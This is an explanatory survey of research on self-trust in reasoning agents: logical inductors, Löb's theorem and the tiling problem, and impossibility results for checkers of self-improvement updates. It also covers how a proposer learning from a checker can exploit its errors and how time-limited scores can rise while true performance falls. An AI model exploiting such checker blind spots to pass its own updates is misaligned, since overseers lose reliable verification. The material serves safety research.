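A logical inductor's early beliefs can be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that on day 17 it might give "A and B" a probability of 12 percent and B alone 1 percent. The usual formula would then make the probability of A given B 1,200 percent, so their definition caps it at 100 percent. They also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its probabilities in any way on a finite number of days. This holds even if we set every probability to 0 for the first million days.

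Nor can any program calculate how long we must wait for good beliefs. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below $1 and name a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking prices after the named days. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem. The price of any other sentence has a limit below $1, so we would eventually see it fall below some level after the day named for that level. Since no program can decide which sentences are theorems, no program can name these days.

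Like any non-dogmatic reasoner, a logical inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor does learn to expect that no proof of a contradiction in PA has fewer than f(n) symbols, where n is the current day. In practice, this is most of what someone relying on PA needs.

### Is it rational to update in other ways?

Demski argues that Bayesian updating is not the most serious loss, although many people consider it part of what rationality means. His argument builds on a view that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called radical probabilism. In Jeffrey's example, someone glimpses a piece of cloth in poor light and becomes more confident that it is green, but has not learned any statement for certain that they could update on. An orthodox Bayesian can answer that they have learned what their experience was like. Jeffrey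 doubted that a signal becomes a certain observation at any point between the eye and the finished belief.

Thinking raises the same difficulty. An hour's work on a conjecture can make a mathematician more confident in it even if she proves nothing. Unless the change raises a probability from 0, we can describe it as an update on some invented piece of evidence. But if we choose the evidence afterwards to fit the change, Bayes' rule excludes almost no change in confidence.

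The Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating relies on a bookmaker who knows in advance how the agent will change its mind. Demski considers this unfair unless the agent knows it too. He thinks an agent may change its beliefs without following Bayes' rule, but shouldn't expect them to move in a particular direction. It should also trust a good process of reasoning, but not necessarily whatever it believes next. A logical inductor trusts the later prices that its algorithm defines, but has no similar reason to trust tomorrow's output from a computer that a cosmic ray might corrupt.

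In some ways this standard is stricter than the Bayesian one. Suppose a Bayesian is sure that a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, independently on each toss, and starts with even odds between the two hypotheses. The coin actually lands heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times, and so on. Each head doubles the odds on the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. The odds go from 2 to 1 in favour, to 16 to 1 against, to about two million to 1 in favour, and keep swinging more widely. A trader could make money on every swing, so a logical inductor can't behave like this. The Bayesian can reply that the prior should have included this sequence. But a prior that includes every computable sequence, like the one Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is uncomputable.

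Eisenstat's untrollable prior keeps Bayesian updating and is still computable, but it barely learns from patterns, which is what logical inductors do best. Appel tried to add that ability, but the attempt had its own problems. In Demski's imaginary debate, the Bayesian still hopes for a fully Bayesian theory of logical uncertainty but admits to not having one.

### Was the standard chosen because it could be met?

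One critic of Demski objects that the Dutch book idea adds nothing here. The critic argues that whether a bet is fair depends on what the agent could have known, and that we accept traders limited to polynomial time as fair opponents only because we have an algorithm that can withstand them. If so, we could have looked directly for the best achievable reasoner without mentioning bets.

Demski replies that the criterion came first and was the hard part, and that the algorithm followed soon afterwards. The criterion also explains why so many good properties occur together. This is a good reason to think that it captures something important about reasoning, but it doesn't justify limiting traders to polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose that limit for mathematical convenience and say that others would work. Allowing only faster traders would give a less capable reasoner that needs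 less computing time. A slower trader who has time to calculate the digits of pi can still buy the correct ones at 10 cents each, so the bookmaker who defeats ordinary reasoners can defeat a logical inductor too.

The other main objection is that properties in the limit tell us little about real agents, which exist for a finite time. The theorem about changing finitely many days makes this objection very strong, because it implies that any finite record of beliefs is consistent with the criterion. No amount of observation could therefore establish whether a machine satisfies it.

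The algorithm is easier to defend than the criterion because it has a guarantee that holds every day. The merged trader never gains more than $1, and the other traders' losses subtract at most $2 from its gain, so the kth trader with a budget of b dollars is never ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, this is $6,144. But a trader that can spot an interesting pattern may be billions of places down the list, where the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

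Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use and describe its runtime as "abysmal". It also can't focus on the questions that matter for a decision. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which no computer can run but which shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggest trying a small set of fast traders in a limited domain, with approximate prices, but leave open whether this would work well.

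An agent that acts on its beliefs needs to trust its later choices as well as its later probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's earlier stage trusts a later one if it doesn't want to modify it. They want this to hold even when the earlier stage can't predict what the later one will do. Logical inductors do something similar for beliefs, since they trust prices they can't yet calculate. For actions, Demski and colleagues first prove a result for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but they have to assume that its choices never work against one another. They find this unsatisfying because it amounts to assuming that the agent already considers its own decisions good, so they look for assumptions that would require the agent to reason about those decisions.

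## Self-trust and Löb's theorem

An agent that acts only on what it can prove has more trouble trusting itself than a logical inductor does. It can use any proof it already has, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that it can't prove its future proofs will be correct.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. For a single sentence A, the soundness of PA means that if PA proves A, then A. Löb's theorem states that PA proves this conditional only when it also proves A. For example, if PA proved "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it would also prove the conjecture.

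Write □A for "PA proves A". Using Gödel's method of self-reference, we can build a sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then A". Now suppose PA proves "if □A, then A". The following argument then works inside PA:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Then there is also a proof of "if □L, then A", because the two are equivalent.
2. PA can verify any proof, so there is also a proof of □L.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of A.
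4. By assumption, if there is a proof of A, then A.
5. So if □L, then A. This is what L states, so PA has proved L.
6. Since PA has proved L, it can also prove □L, and step 5 then gives A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is "0 = 1". PA refutes 0 = 1, so "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "PA is consistent". PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1. Löb's theorem holds for every theory that includes PA and has axioms a program can list.

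### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, showed that this causes trouble for agents that design their own successors. The draft calls an agent "tiling" if it approves of building agents very much like itself, so that the same pattern repeats.

Their agent acts only after proving, in some theory T that includes PA, that the action will achieve its goal. Building a successor is one of the available actions. They wanted the agent to meet three conditions:

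- T is consistent.
- The agent can approve a successor without working out in advance what the successor will do. If it could predict every action, the successor would hardly be smarter.
- The successor's theory is as strong as T.

The obvious design gives the successor the same theory and the same rule for acting. The parent then tries to reason as follows about any action b:

1. The successor will take b only if it has proved in T that b achieves the goal. (The parent can verify this from the successor's code.)
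2. So if the successor takes b, T proves that b achieves the goal.
3. If T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve the goal.
4. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The third line fails because it is the conditional in Löb's theorem, so T proves it for a particular b only if T already proves that taking b would achieve the goal. For every action the successor might take, the parent could look for such a proof or prove that the successor won't take it, but then it would be doing the successor's thinking in advance. The Löbian obstacle is that the parent can trust the successor's proofs only where it can already prove their conclusions itself.

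In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that a proof-based agent has the same difficulty with its own future, even if it never builds a successor. If it will later be able to blow up the Earth, it can't prove that it won't find a proof in favour of doing so. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had helped refine the paper, gave the example of an agent that can kill itself in exchange for $10. The agent can prove what the $10 will do, but it can't prove that staying alive will turn out better.

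A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T1 be PA plus the principle that everything PA proves is true, let T2 add the same principle about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses PA. The agent that uses PA can't approve a successor of the same strength. Each step also loses theorems. For example, T1 proves that PA is consistent, but PA does not.

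Starting with a stronger theory allows a longer chain of successors, but the chain still ends. We can combine all these theories into one, and an agent that uses the combined theory can approve a successor that uses T1,000,000 or any other theory on the list. But it has to pick one, and only finitely many successors can follow from there. Logicians can extend the list far beyond this point by numbering theories with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is also finite.

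### A false belief or an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that keep the theories from getting weaker. One uses an infinite sequence of theories U0, U1, U2, ..., each of which includes the principle that the next one's proofs are correct. Without a safeguard, these theories are inconsistent. They all have the same form, so U0 can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in U0 into a proof in U1. Since U0 includes the principle that U1's proofs are correct, it can then prove that its own proofs are correct, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

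As a safeguard, Un includes the principle only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. PA can check this for any particular n, so each agent can approve the next. But the argument that raises every index needs the condition to hold for all n, and PA can't prove that. The construction keeps the theories consistent and equally strong, but U0 can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. U0 therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent, so the agents believe something that almost every mathematician thinks is false.

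The other construction uses a single theory containing a number κ that the axioms never specify. One axiom states that if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. If the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps, and both can use the same theory. If κ were 10, trust would run out after ten generations. But the axioms are consistent with κ being any natural number, so we can see from outside the theory that the chain can be as long as we like. The parent still doesn't fully trust its successor, though, and it's hard to say what an agent would mean by κ.

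### Changing what gives permission to act

A few months later, Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, studied a simpler machine, which is allowed to perform some action once it has proved a certain sentence A. Suppose it builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine can conclude that A is provable but can't infer A from this, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed. It may not even be able to act on its own results, because a short argument can show that a proof of A exists when the proof itself is too long to write out.

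Letting the machine act on a proof that A is provable could fix these cases, but Weaver shows that this isn't enough when the machine needs to prove that every number n has some property A(n). The machine might prove that each A(n) is provable and still be unable to prove the general statement. No consistent theory of this kind can always make this inference. For example, let A(n) be the claim that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in the machine's own theory. If n doesn't encode one, a finite check proves A(n). If n does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The machine can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that every A(n) is provable. If it could then infer the general statement, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

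Weaver's solution is to add a predicate, "assertible", which roughly means that a sentence has a perfect justification. The axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible", but not the reverse. For claims about assertibility, they also omit the law of excluded middle, which says that either a sentence or its negation holds. With these restrictions, the theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible, without proving that it is consistent. Weaver then lets the machine treat "A is assertible" as permitting any action that A permits.

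Löb's theorem still applies to this theory. Weaver avoids the problem by building the trust into the rule for acting, which he justifies with a proof about the machine. If the original axioms are true statements about numbers, the theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. It isn't enough for the original axioms to be consistent. If the machine starts from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, its theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and therefore that every sentence is assertible, so the rule permits any action.

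Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder, because the parent has to vouch for all of the successor's judgments at once. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the successor think but not act, which makes it an assistant again. For successors that do act, Weaver requires a proof that the goal is "assertibly ... assertibly assertible", with "assertibly" repeated κ1 times for the first agent, κ2 = κ1 − 1 times for the second, and one time fewer for each later agent, without end. Ordinary natural numbers can't decrease forever, but they can satisfy any finite number of these conditions on the κs, so the whole set is consistent. Weaver considers this solution as nonstandard as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, and doubts that the problem as stated has a standard one.

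### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

Christiano suggested replacing proofs with probabilities. With Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, he proved in 2013 that a fully coherent reasoner can have almost exact knowledge of its own probabilities. If its probability for A lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain of that fact. The error can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

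The sentence "my probability for this sentence is less than 1/2" shows why. Suppose the reasoner knew its probabilities exactly. If its probability for the sentence were less than 1/2, it would be certain that the sentence is true, so the probability would be 1, a contradiction. If the probability were 1/2 or more, it would be certain that the sentence is false, so the probability would be 0, which is also a contradiction. If a small error is allowed, the probability can be exactly 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that the probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, and even between 0.49999 and 0.50001, but it never becomes certain whether the probability is below, above or equal to 1/2.

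Yudkowsky recalls in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that before reaching this result, the researchers spent a week proving that version after version of Christiano's idea wouldn't work. A day after their workshop was due to end, they found one that might work. He adds that they would have ended up with just another set of impossibility results if they hadn't expected a rational agent to be able to meet some version of the condition. This expectation came from outside the mathematics, and it kept them looking for a weaker version.

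Yudkowsky also warned that this didn't resolve the Löbian obstacle. One problem is that a fully coherent reasoner is uncomputable, for the reason the Sorter argument gives. Christiano reported in the discussion of the tiling paper that his group had an algorithm that satisfied a similar principle if it could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts. But they had found no algorithm that both satisfied the principle and was certain that it did, so they had achieved only part of the self-trust.

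Another problem is that probabilities can fall as evidence comes in, while a proof stays valid when we add axioms. A parent can safely adopt a conclusion that its successor has proved from axioms they share. But if the successor is 99 percent sure that an action is safe, the parent may know something that would lower that probability to 40 percent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should make decisions.

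### Giving up knowledge of one's own beliefs

Step 2 in the proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in PA. The corresponding principle for beliefs is positive introspection: an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief either assume this principle or imply it. These logics also assume that agents accept the consequences of what they accept, and accept everything the logic proves. Löb's theorem follows once we add self-referential sentences.

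In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows that whatever it knows is true, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence, including contradictions. The standard logic of belief rules out believing a contradiction, but Löb's theorem implies that the agent believes one.

Ahrenbach drops positive introspection, so an agent that believes A no longer has to believe that it believes A. Its beliefs only have to leave open the possibility that it knows A. This blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem, but the part of the logic that concerns knowledge still faces a simpler paradox that David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960.

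The sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" leads to a contradiction in any logic where whatever the agent knows is true and the agent knows whatever the logic proves. If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, which is what the sentence states. This proves the sentence, so the agent knows it after all. The argument doesn't use positive introspection, and it doesn't work for belief, because beliefs can be false. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for human-like agents has to allow self-referential sentences, but a logic with these two rules for knowledge can't allow this one.

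Even for belief, the repair suits people better than it suits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent. People often don't notice what they believe, but an agent that keeps a record of its proofs can look up what it has proved, so it has positive introspection even if its designers didn't require it.

### Does trust require a proof of soundness?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem comes from a bad definition of trust. Whether a logic is sound depends on what its symbols stand for, and reasoning inside the logic can't settle that. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason without error and still reach false conclusions about a game. Any agent that acts on its own proofs must therefore believe, on grounds outside the logic, that the logic fits the world. The post argues that this belief also covers proofs from other agents that use the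 same logic, so the agent can delegate to them without proving that the logic is sound.

A commenter asked what such an agent would do differently. Suppose an agent that reasons in a logic L also believes that L is sound. If this belief affects its reasoning, it is using a stronger logic than L. It can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that share its extra belief, including agents like itself. If it instead believes that L together with this very belief is sound, the result is almost always inconsistent. If the belief doesn't affect its reasoning or its actions, the obstacle remains. The author replied that the other agent needs no belief about soundness, because it only has to produce proofs in L.

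This reply works for an assistant that only looks for proofs, a case Weaver had already shown how to handle by changing the rule for acting. It fails when a successor must approve its own successor, because the first successor then needs the extra belief too.

The post is still right that trusting a way of reasoning is different from proving it sound. Löb's theorem supports only the conclusion that no consistent reasoner of this kind can prove its own soundness. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a stronger claim in *Embedded Agency*, that the obstacle makes it impossible to consistently trust reasoning systems more powerful than one's own. But the theorem doesn't imply that no agent can reasonably rely on itself. Mathematicians rely on PA because they understand its axioms and have used them for over a century without finding a contradiction. A proof of soundness inside PA would add little,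 since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own soundness.

The theorem does create a problem for designers, because this kind of confidence isn't a proof, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent acts only on proofs. To let the agent approve a successor as strong as itself, designers have to give it another rule and explain why that rule is safe.

### Do these results matter for systems that learn?

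Yudkowsky wrote in his 2013 post that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but he defended it with an analogy to chess. A program that played perfectly with unlimited computing power would be far from a practical chess computer, he argued, but anyone who couldn't describe such a program would be confused about the game. He also argued that an agent that modifies itself many times needs something like proof. If each of 1,000 modifications has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 63 percent. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true.

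Several commenters were unconvinced. One compared the paper to a study of how to keep the Chinese economy from shrinking, since that economy is also a powerful process that improves itself. He or she thought there were so many possible models of AI that work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. Wei Dai thought the obstacle had more to do with basing decisions only on proofs than with self-modification, and wanted researchers to understand logical uncertainty first.

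An example in *Embedded Agency* supports Wei Dai's diagnosis, because the agent in it has no successor to trust. The agent can take $5 or $10 and looks for proofs about what each choice would yield. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and the second half is vacuously true when it doesn't take the $10. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

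A commenter called Nick raised a different doubt, arguing that evolution produced people who can reason about themselves without being stopped by Löb's theorem, so ordinary AI development would probably do the same. Christiano answered that the same argument would have discouraged early logicians from formalizing reasoning, since people already reasoned well without formal rules. He accepted that the impossibility proof covers only certain agents, but pointed out that nobody had described an agent without the problem. He wrote that moving to probabilities "softens the impossibility proofs, but we still lack possibility proofs".

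Christiano and Yudkowsky both defended the work, but to different degrees. Neither expected the Löbian obstacle itself to destroy the world. Yudkowsky saw it as a precise example of a wider difficulty with agents that reason about themselves. He expected that wider difficulty to be disastrous, because it would make the agents' goals unstable as they modified themselves. Christiano, who described his views as "somewhat less extreme", thought mainly that people would be better prepared for powerful AI if they understood how it reasoned. He guessed that they would probably need this understanding to build powerful AI at all, in which case the research would make little difference to the outcome. But he thought they might build it without this understanding.

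Developers have since trained very capable systems without any theory of how an agent should reason about itself. Because those systems don't act only on proofs, Löb's theorem doesn't directly limit what they can approve. In a 2016 assessment, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was already sceptical that the obstacle was important, but allowed that future reliable reasoners might meet some of the same difficulties that arise in mathematical proof.

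The central question in later research on tiling doesn't depend on agents being proof-based. The project description *seeking collaborators* defines the problem as working out when one agent will deliberately modify another, usually its future self. A later section covers tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility.

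## Approving improvements without errors or missed opportunities

An agent that acts only on proofs has to reject some safe successors. We might hope that a checker that doesn't need proofs could do better. Developers often check a proposed update with tests, a reward model or a second AI system. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what any program that checks updates can guarantee, however it works.

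They treat agents as programs and give each program a true score. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q has the higher score. The checker is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects the update. It should meet two conditions:

- Soundness: it accepts only improvements.
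- Non-conservatism: it accepts every improvement.

No checker meets both conditions, although each is easy to meet alone. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything never misses an improvement.

### A candidate that contradicts its checker

Let p be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0. We can write a candidate q that contains its own code, using the trick behind Contrary, the program that defeated Sorter. It runs the checker on the update from p to q, then outputs 0 if the checker accepts and 1 if the checker rejects. If the checker accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the checker isn't sound. If the checker rejects q, then q scores 1 and the checker has missed an improvement.

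The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some program scores higher than another. For a fixed p, the result is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide which programs have a given behavioural property, unless all of them have it or none do. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and claim no new mathematical techniques. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also prove that improvement is undecidable in general.

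### Easier tasks that turn out to be impossible too

The checker can still fail even if it doesn't have to judge every candidate, but only has to take a program that lists proposals and return one improvement if the list contains any. Suppose the list is one special candidate followed by endless copies of p. The special candidate runs the search on this same list, then outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if not. If the search picks it, the search has returned something that isn't an improvement. Otherwise, the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

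Allowing occasional errors doesn't help either. Suppose a checker tosses coins, always halts, and has at most a 1/3 chance of being wrong about any given update. Since it always halts, each update can lead to only finitely many sequences of tosses. Another program could try them all, calculate the exact probability that the checker accepts, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would never be wrong, so neither it nor the coin-tossing checker can exist.

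Keeping the checker's code secret might stop people from writing the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate would still exist, so the guarantee would still be false. The theorem doesn't cover a checker that consults a person, and Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But a person might not be able to meet both conditions either, since people can't always tell whether a program will halt.

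Designers can instead drop non-conservatism. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. This is sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that every checker of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. No program can list every improvement, because that would require recognizing every case in which the current program runs forever. A program can list every improvement that has a proof, so if only finitely many improvements lacked proofs, we could add those by hand and get a program that lists them all.

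With the simple score, the checker misses only an unusual kind of improvement, where p runs forever and the checker's axioms can't prove that it does. If p halts, we can prove that q is better by running both programs. With a more demanding score, such as whether a program answers every possible question correctly, some more ordinary improvements would also be unprovable.

### What a time limit restores

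Both guarantees are possible again if designers limit what the checker has to consider. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the checker looks at no more than B proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. The checker can then run each candidate for T steps and return the first that beats the current program. It never returns a candidate that isn't an improvement, and it finds an improvement if there is one among the B proposals. Both guarantees apply to the time-limited score. A candidate can no longer contradict the checker by running it, because the checker takes more than T steps and the candidate would run out of time. The limits can be any computable function of the inputs, so the checker can allow more time for larger programs.

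Moser and colleagues also used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to write the theorems about single verdicts, search and time limits. This leaves little doubt that the theorems follow from the definitions, but it can't show that a time-limited score measures what the designers care about.

They prove separately that the time-limited score can rise over a series of updates while the true score falls. Suppose an agent gets all ten of its tasks right but takes too long over each, so its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update then makes it fast at one task and wrong on another. The time-limited score rises to 1, so the checker accepts the update, although the true score has dropped to 9. After five such updates, the agent gets five tasks right quickly and the other five wrong, so both scores are 5.

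Nobody in this example is trying to fool the checker, and no program refers to itself. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. That would reveal the loss here, but for any larger limit there is a similar series of updates, with even slower answers, whose loss it would miss. The problem matters in practice because working self-improvement systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmarks and statistical estimates, as Zhang and colleagues report.

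Whether the agent in the example got worse depends on what its designers wanted. If a late answer is useless, the time-limited score is the true score, and the agent improved. That assumption is plausible for many tasks but much less so for safety, because someone who wants a system never to do a certain kind of harm also cares how it behaves after the first T steps.

### A puzzle that only outsiders can answer

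Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related theorem about systems that are allowed to answer "don't know". It depends on three strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate, on whatever grounds.
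- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that an accurate system that people trust can't reason at human level. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A has the task of determining whether programs halt, and it always finishes. A program G runs A to check whether G itself halts, then loops forever if A answers yes and halts otherwise. If A is accurate, it can't answer yes, because that answer would be false, so G halts. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G halts, but A can never give that answer.

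Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to planning problems, where the task is to find a series of moves that reaches a goal or show that there is none. They also consider a looser standard than accuracy. If a system outputs "halts" with some probability, that probability only has to be within 25 percentage points of the program's real chance of halting. For any such system that always finishes, there is still a program that halts at least 99 percent of the time but for which the system never outputs "halts".

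Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't aim to show that human minds can do things no machine can, as the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem, and their proof doesn't support that conclusion. The people in the proof use an extra premise, that A is accurate. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system that reasons by proof can't prove this kind of premise about itself. But another AI system with the same premise could prove that G halts just as easily. That system would have a puzzle of its own, and so would any new version of A trained to solve A's current puzzle.

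People face such puzzles too. Suppose we ask someone who never says anything false, "Will you avoid answering yes to this question?" They can't answer yes, because doing so would make their answer false. The correct answer is therefore yes, and anyone else who trusts them can give it, but they can't.

Human-level reasoning is therefore the easiest condition to weaken. Its definition requires some chance of success on every problem that a person can solve, so a system that failed only on questions about its own answers wouldn't meet it, even if it outperformed people at everything else. The people's proof that G halts also relies on trusting A, so it fails if A sometimes makes mistakes.

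### Does a bound solve the problem or move it?

Adding a time limit makes these puzzles solvable in principle. To find out whether a program halts within T steps, we can run it for T steps. But Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an accurate system sometimes needs almost that long, even when anyone who trusts the system can give a short proof of the answer.

Their program runs A on the question of whether the program itself will halt within T steps. It halts at once if A outputs "no" and otherwise loops forever. If A output "no" with more than a few steps to spare, the program would halt in time and the answer would be false. So if A has fewer than about T steps to run, it must output "don't know" to avoid an error, even though people who trust A can show in a few lines that the program won't halt within the limit. If T is 10^18 and the computer carries out a billion steps a second, A needs about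 32 years to output a correct "no".

The time limit makes an impossible task possible, but the task can still take too much computation. Increasing T covers more behaviour but takes more computation, and anything that happens after T goes unchecked. The restriction solves the problem if some feasible limit covers everything that matters. Whether such a limit exists depends on the application and can't be determined from the theorems.

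Designers can also restrict which updates they consider. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two kinds of checker over an endless series of updates. One is a classifier that judges updates by measurable features, which safe and unsafe updates may share. Scrivens wants the chances of accepting an unsafe update to add up to a finite total over the series, and the chances of accepting a safe one to add up to an infinite total. Suppose the chance of accepting an unsafe update at step n falls in proportion to 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, such as 1/n². Because the features overlap, a classifier strict enough to achieve this also rejects nearly all safe updates, and the expected number of acceptances is finite even if every proposal is safe.

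Some schedules that lower the risk more slowly can meet both conditions, but progress is still slow. In one of Scrivens's examples, where the chances of accepting an unsafe update add up to 1 over a million steps, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 safe updates.

The other checker accepts only small changes to a system already known to be safe. Suppose the system has a safety margin m, and its behaviour is known to change by at most L for each unit of change in its parameters. Then any change smaller than m/L is safe. This checker can accept a steady share of the safe updates without ever accepting an unsafe one. Scrivens tested it on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. It accepted about 35 percent of the safe updates, but the guarantee relied on an estimate of L. With proven values of L, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 adjustable parameters.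 The difficulty is now finding L rather than judging updates. Scrivens's conditions also concern how many safe updates the checker accepts, not how much those updates improve the system.

### Are the hard cases rare?

Each of these impossibility proofs except Scrivens's constructs a special case that defeats the checker. Such cases needn't stop anyone from checking ordinary programs. Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko argued in Communications of the ACM in 2011 that "in contrast to popular belief, proving termination is not always impossible".

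The share of all programs that is hard depends on the programming language. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied a standard model of a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They proved that a fast method can decide halting for a share of these machines that approaches 100 percent as the machines get larger. This holds for the trivial reason that the tape has an end and almost every randomly chosen machine soon runs off it. Their proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions. Even when such a method exists, the share of cases it covers may grow slowly. According to *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014), Rybalov showed that no method can cover a share that approaches 100 percent exponentially fast.

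Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, considered programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed amount longer than in any other language. In such a language, every method for deciding whether programs halt, even one that makes random choices, fails on at least some fixed fraction of the programs up to any large enough length. If a method failed on almost none of them, we could use it to write a short description of exactly how many of them halt, but they prove that this number has no short description.

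Programmers don't write programs at random, though. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 software verification competition. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying programs that always halt, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. When the models answered only if ten attempts agreed, their results under the competition's rules would have put them behind only the winning tool. They were much worse at proving their answers. When they correctly said a program could run forever, they gave a valid formal proof only about 41 percent of the time. They also did worse on longer programs.

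These results are good evidence that a checker can be useful for ordinary code despite the theorems. They are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because proposed updates aren't a random sample of ordinary code. If the system that proposes updates learns from the checker's decisions, it may produce more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts, and error rates measured beforehand will then be too low. Moser and colleagues consider this a realistic way for proposals to come to depend on the checker. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might face problems that involve calls to themselves. Neither team estimates how often such cases would arise.

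## Decision rules that would choose to replace themselves

The checkers in the previous section judged updates by a score that someone else had chosen. An agent can also use its decision rule to judge the rule itself. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it never strictly prefers to switch to another.

Some reasons for wanting to switch are harmless. An agent that expects to forget something important, or to start caring about different things, may want to restrict its future choices whatever rule it follows. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) therefore applies the test only to agents that expect to update their beliefs correctly, keep the same values and stick to their rule. The two most popular decision rules fail even this restricted test.

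### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. You may take only the first box or both. The second box always contains $1,000. The first contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well things are likely to go given that you perform it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause. The money is already in the first box or it isn't, and taking the second box adds $1,000 either way, so it recommends taking both.

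Now suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it. The rewrite would affect the prediction, so the agent has to count that effect, and it calculates that becoming an agent that takes one box is worth $979,000 more than staying as it is. Causal decision theory therefore recommends adopting another rule.

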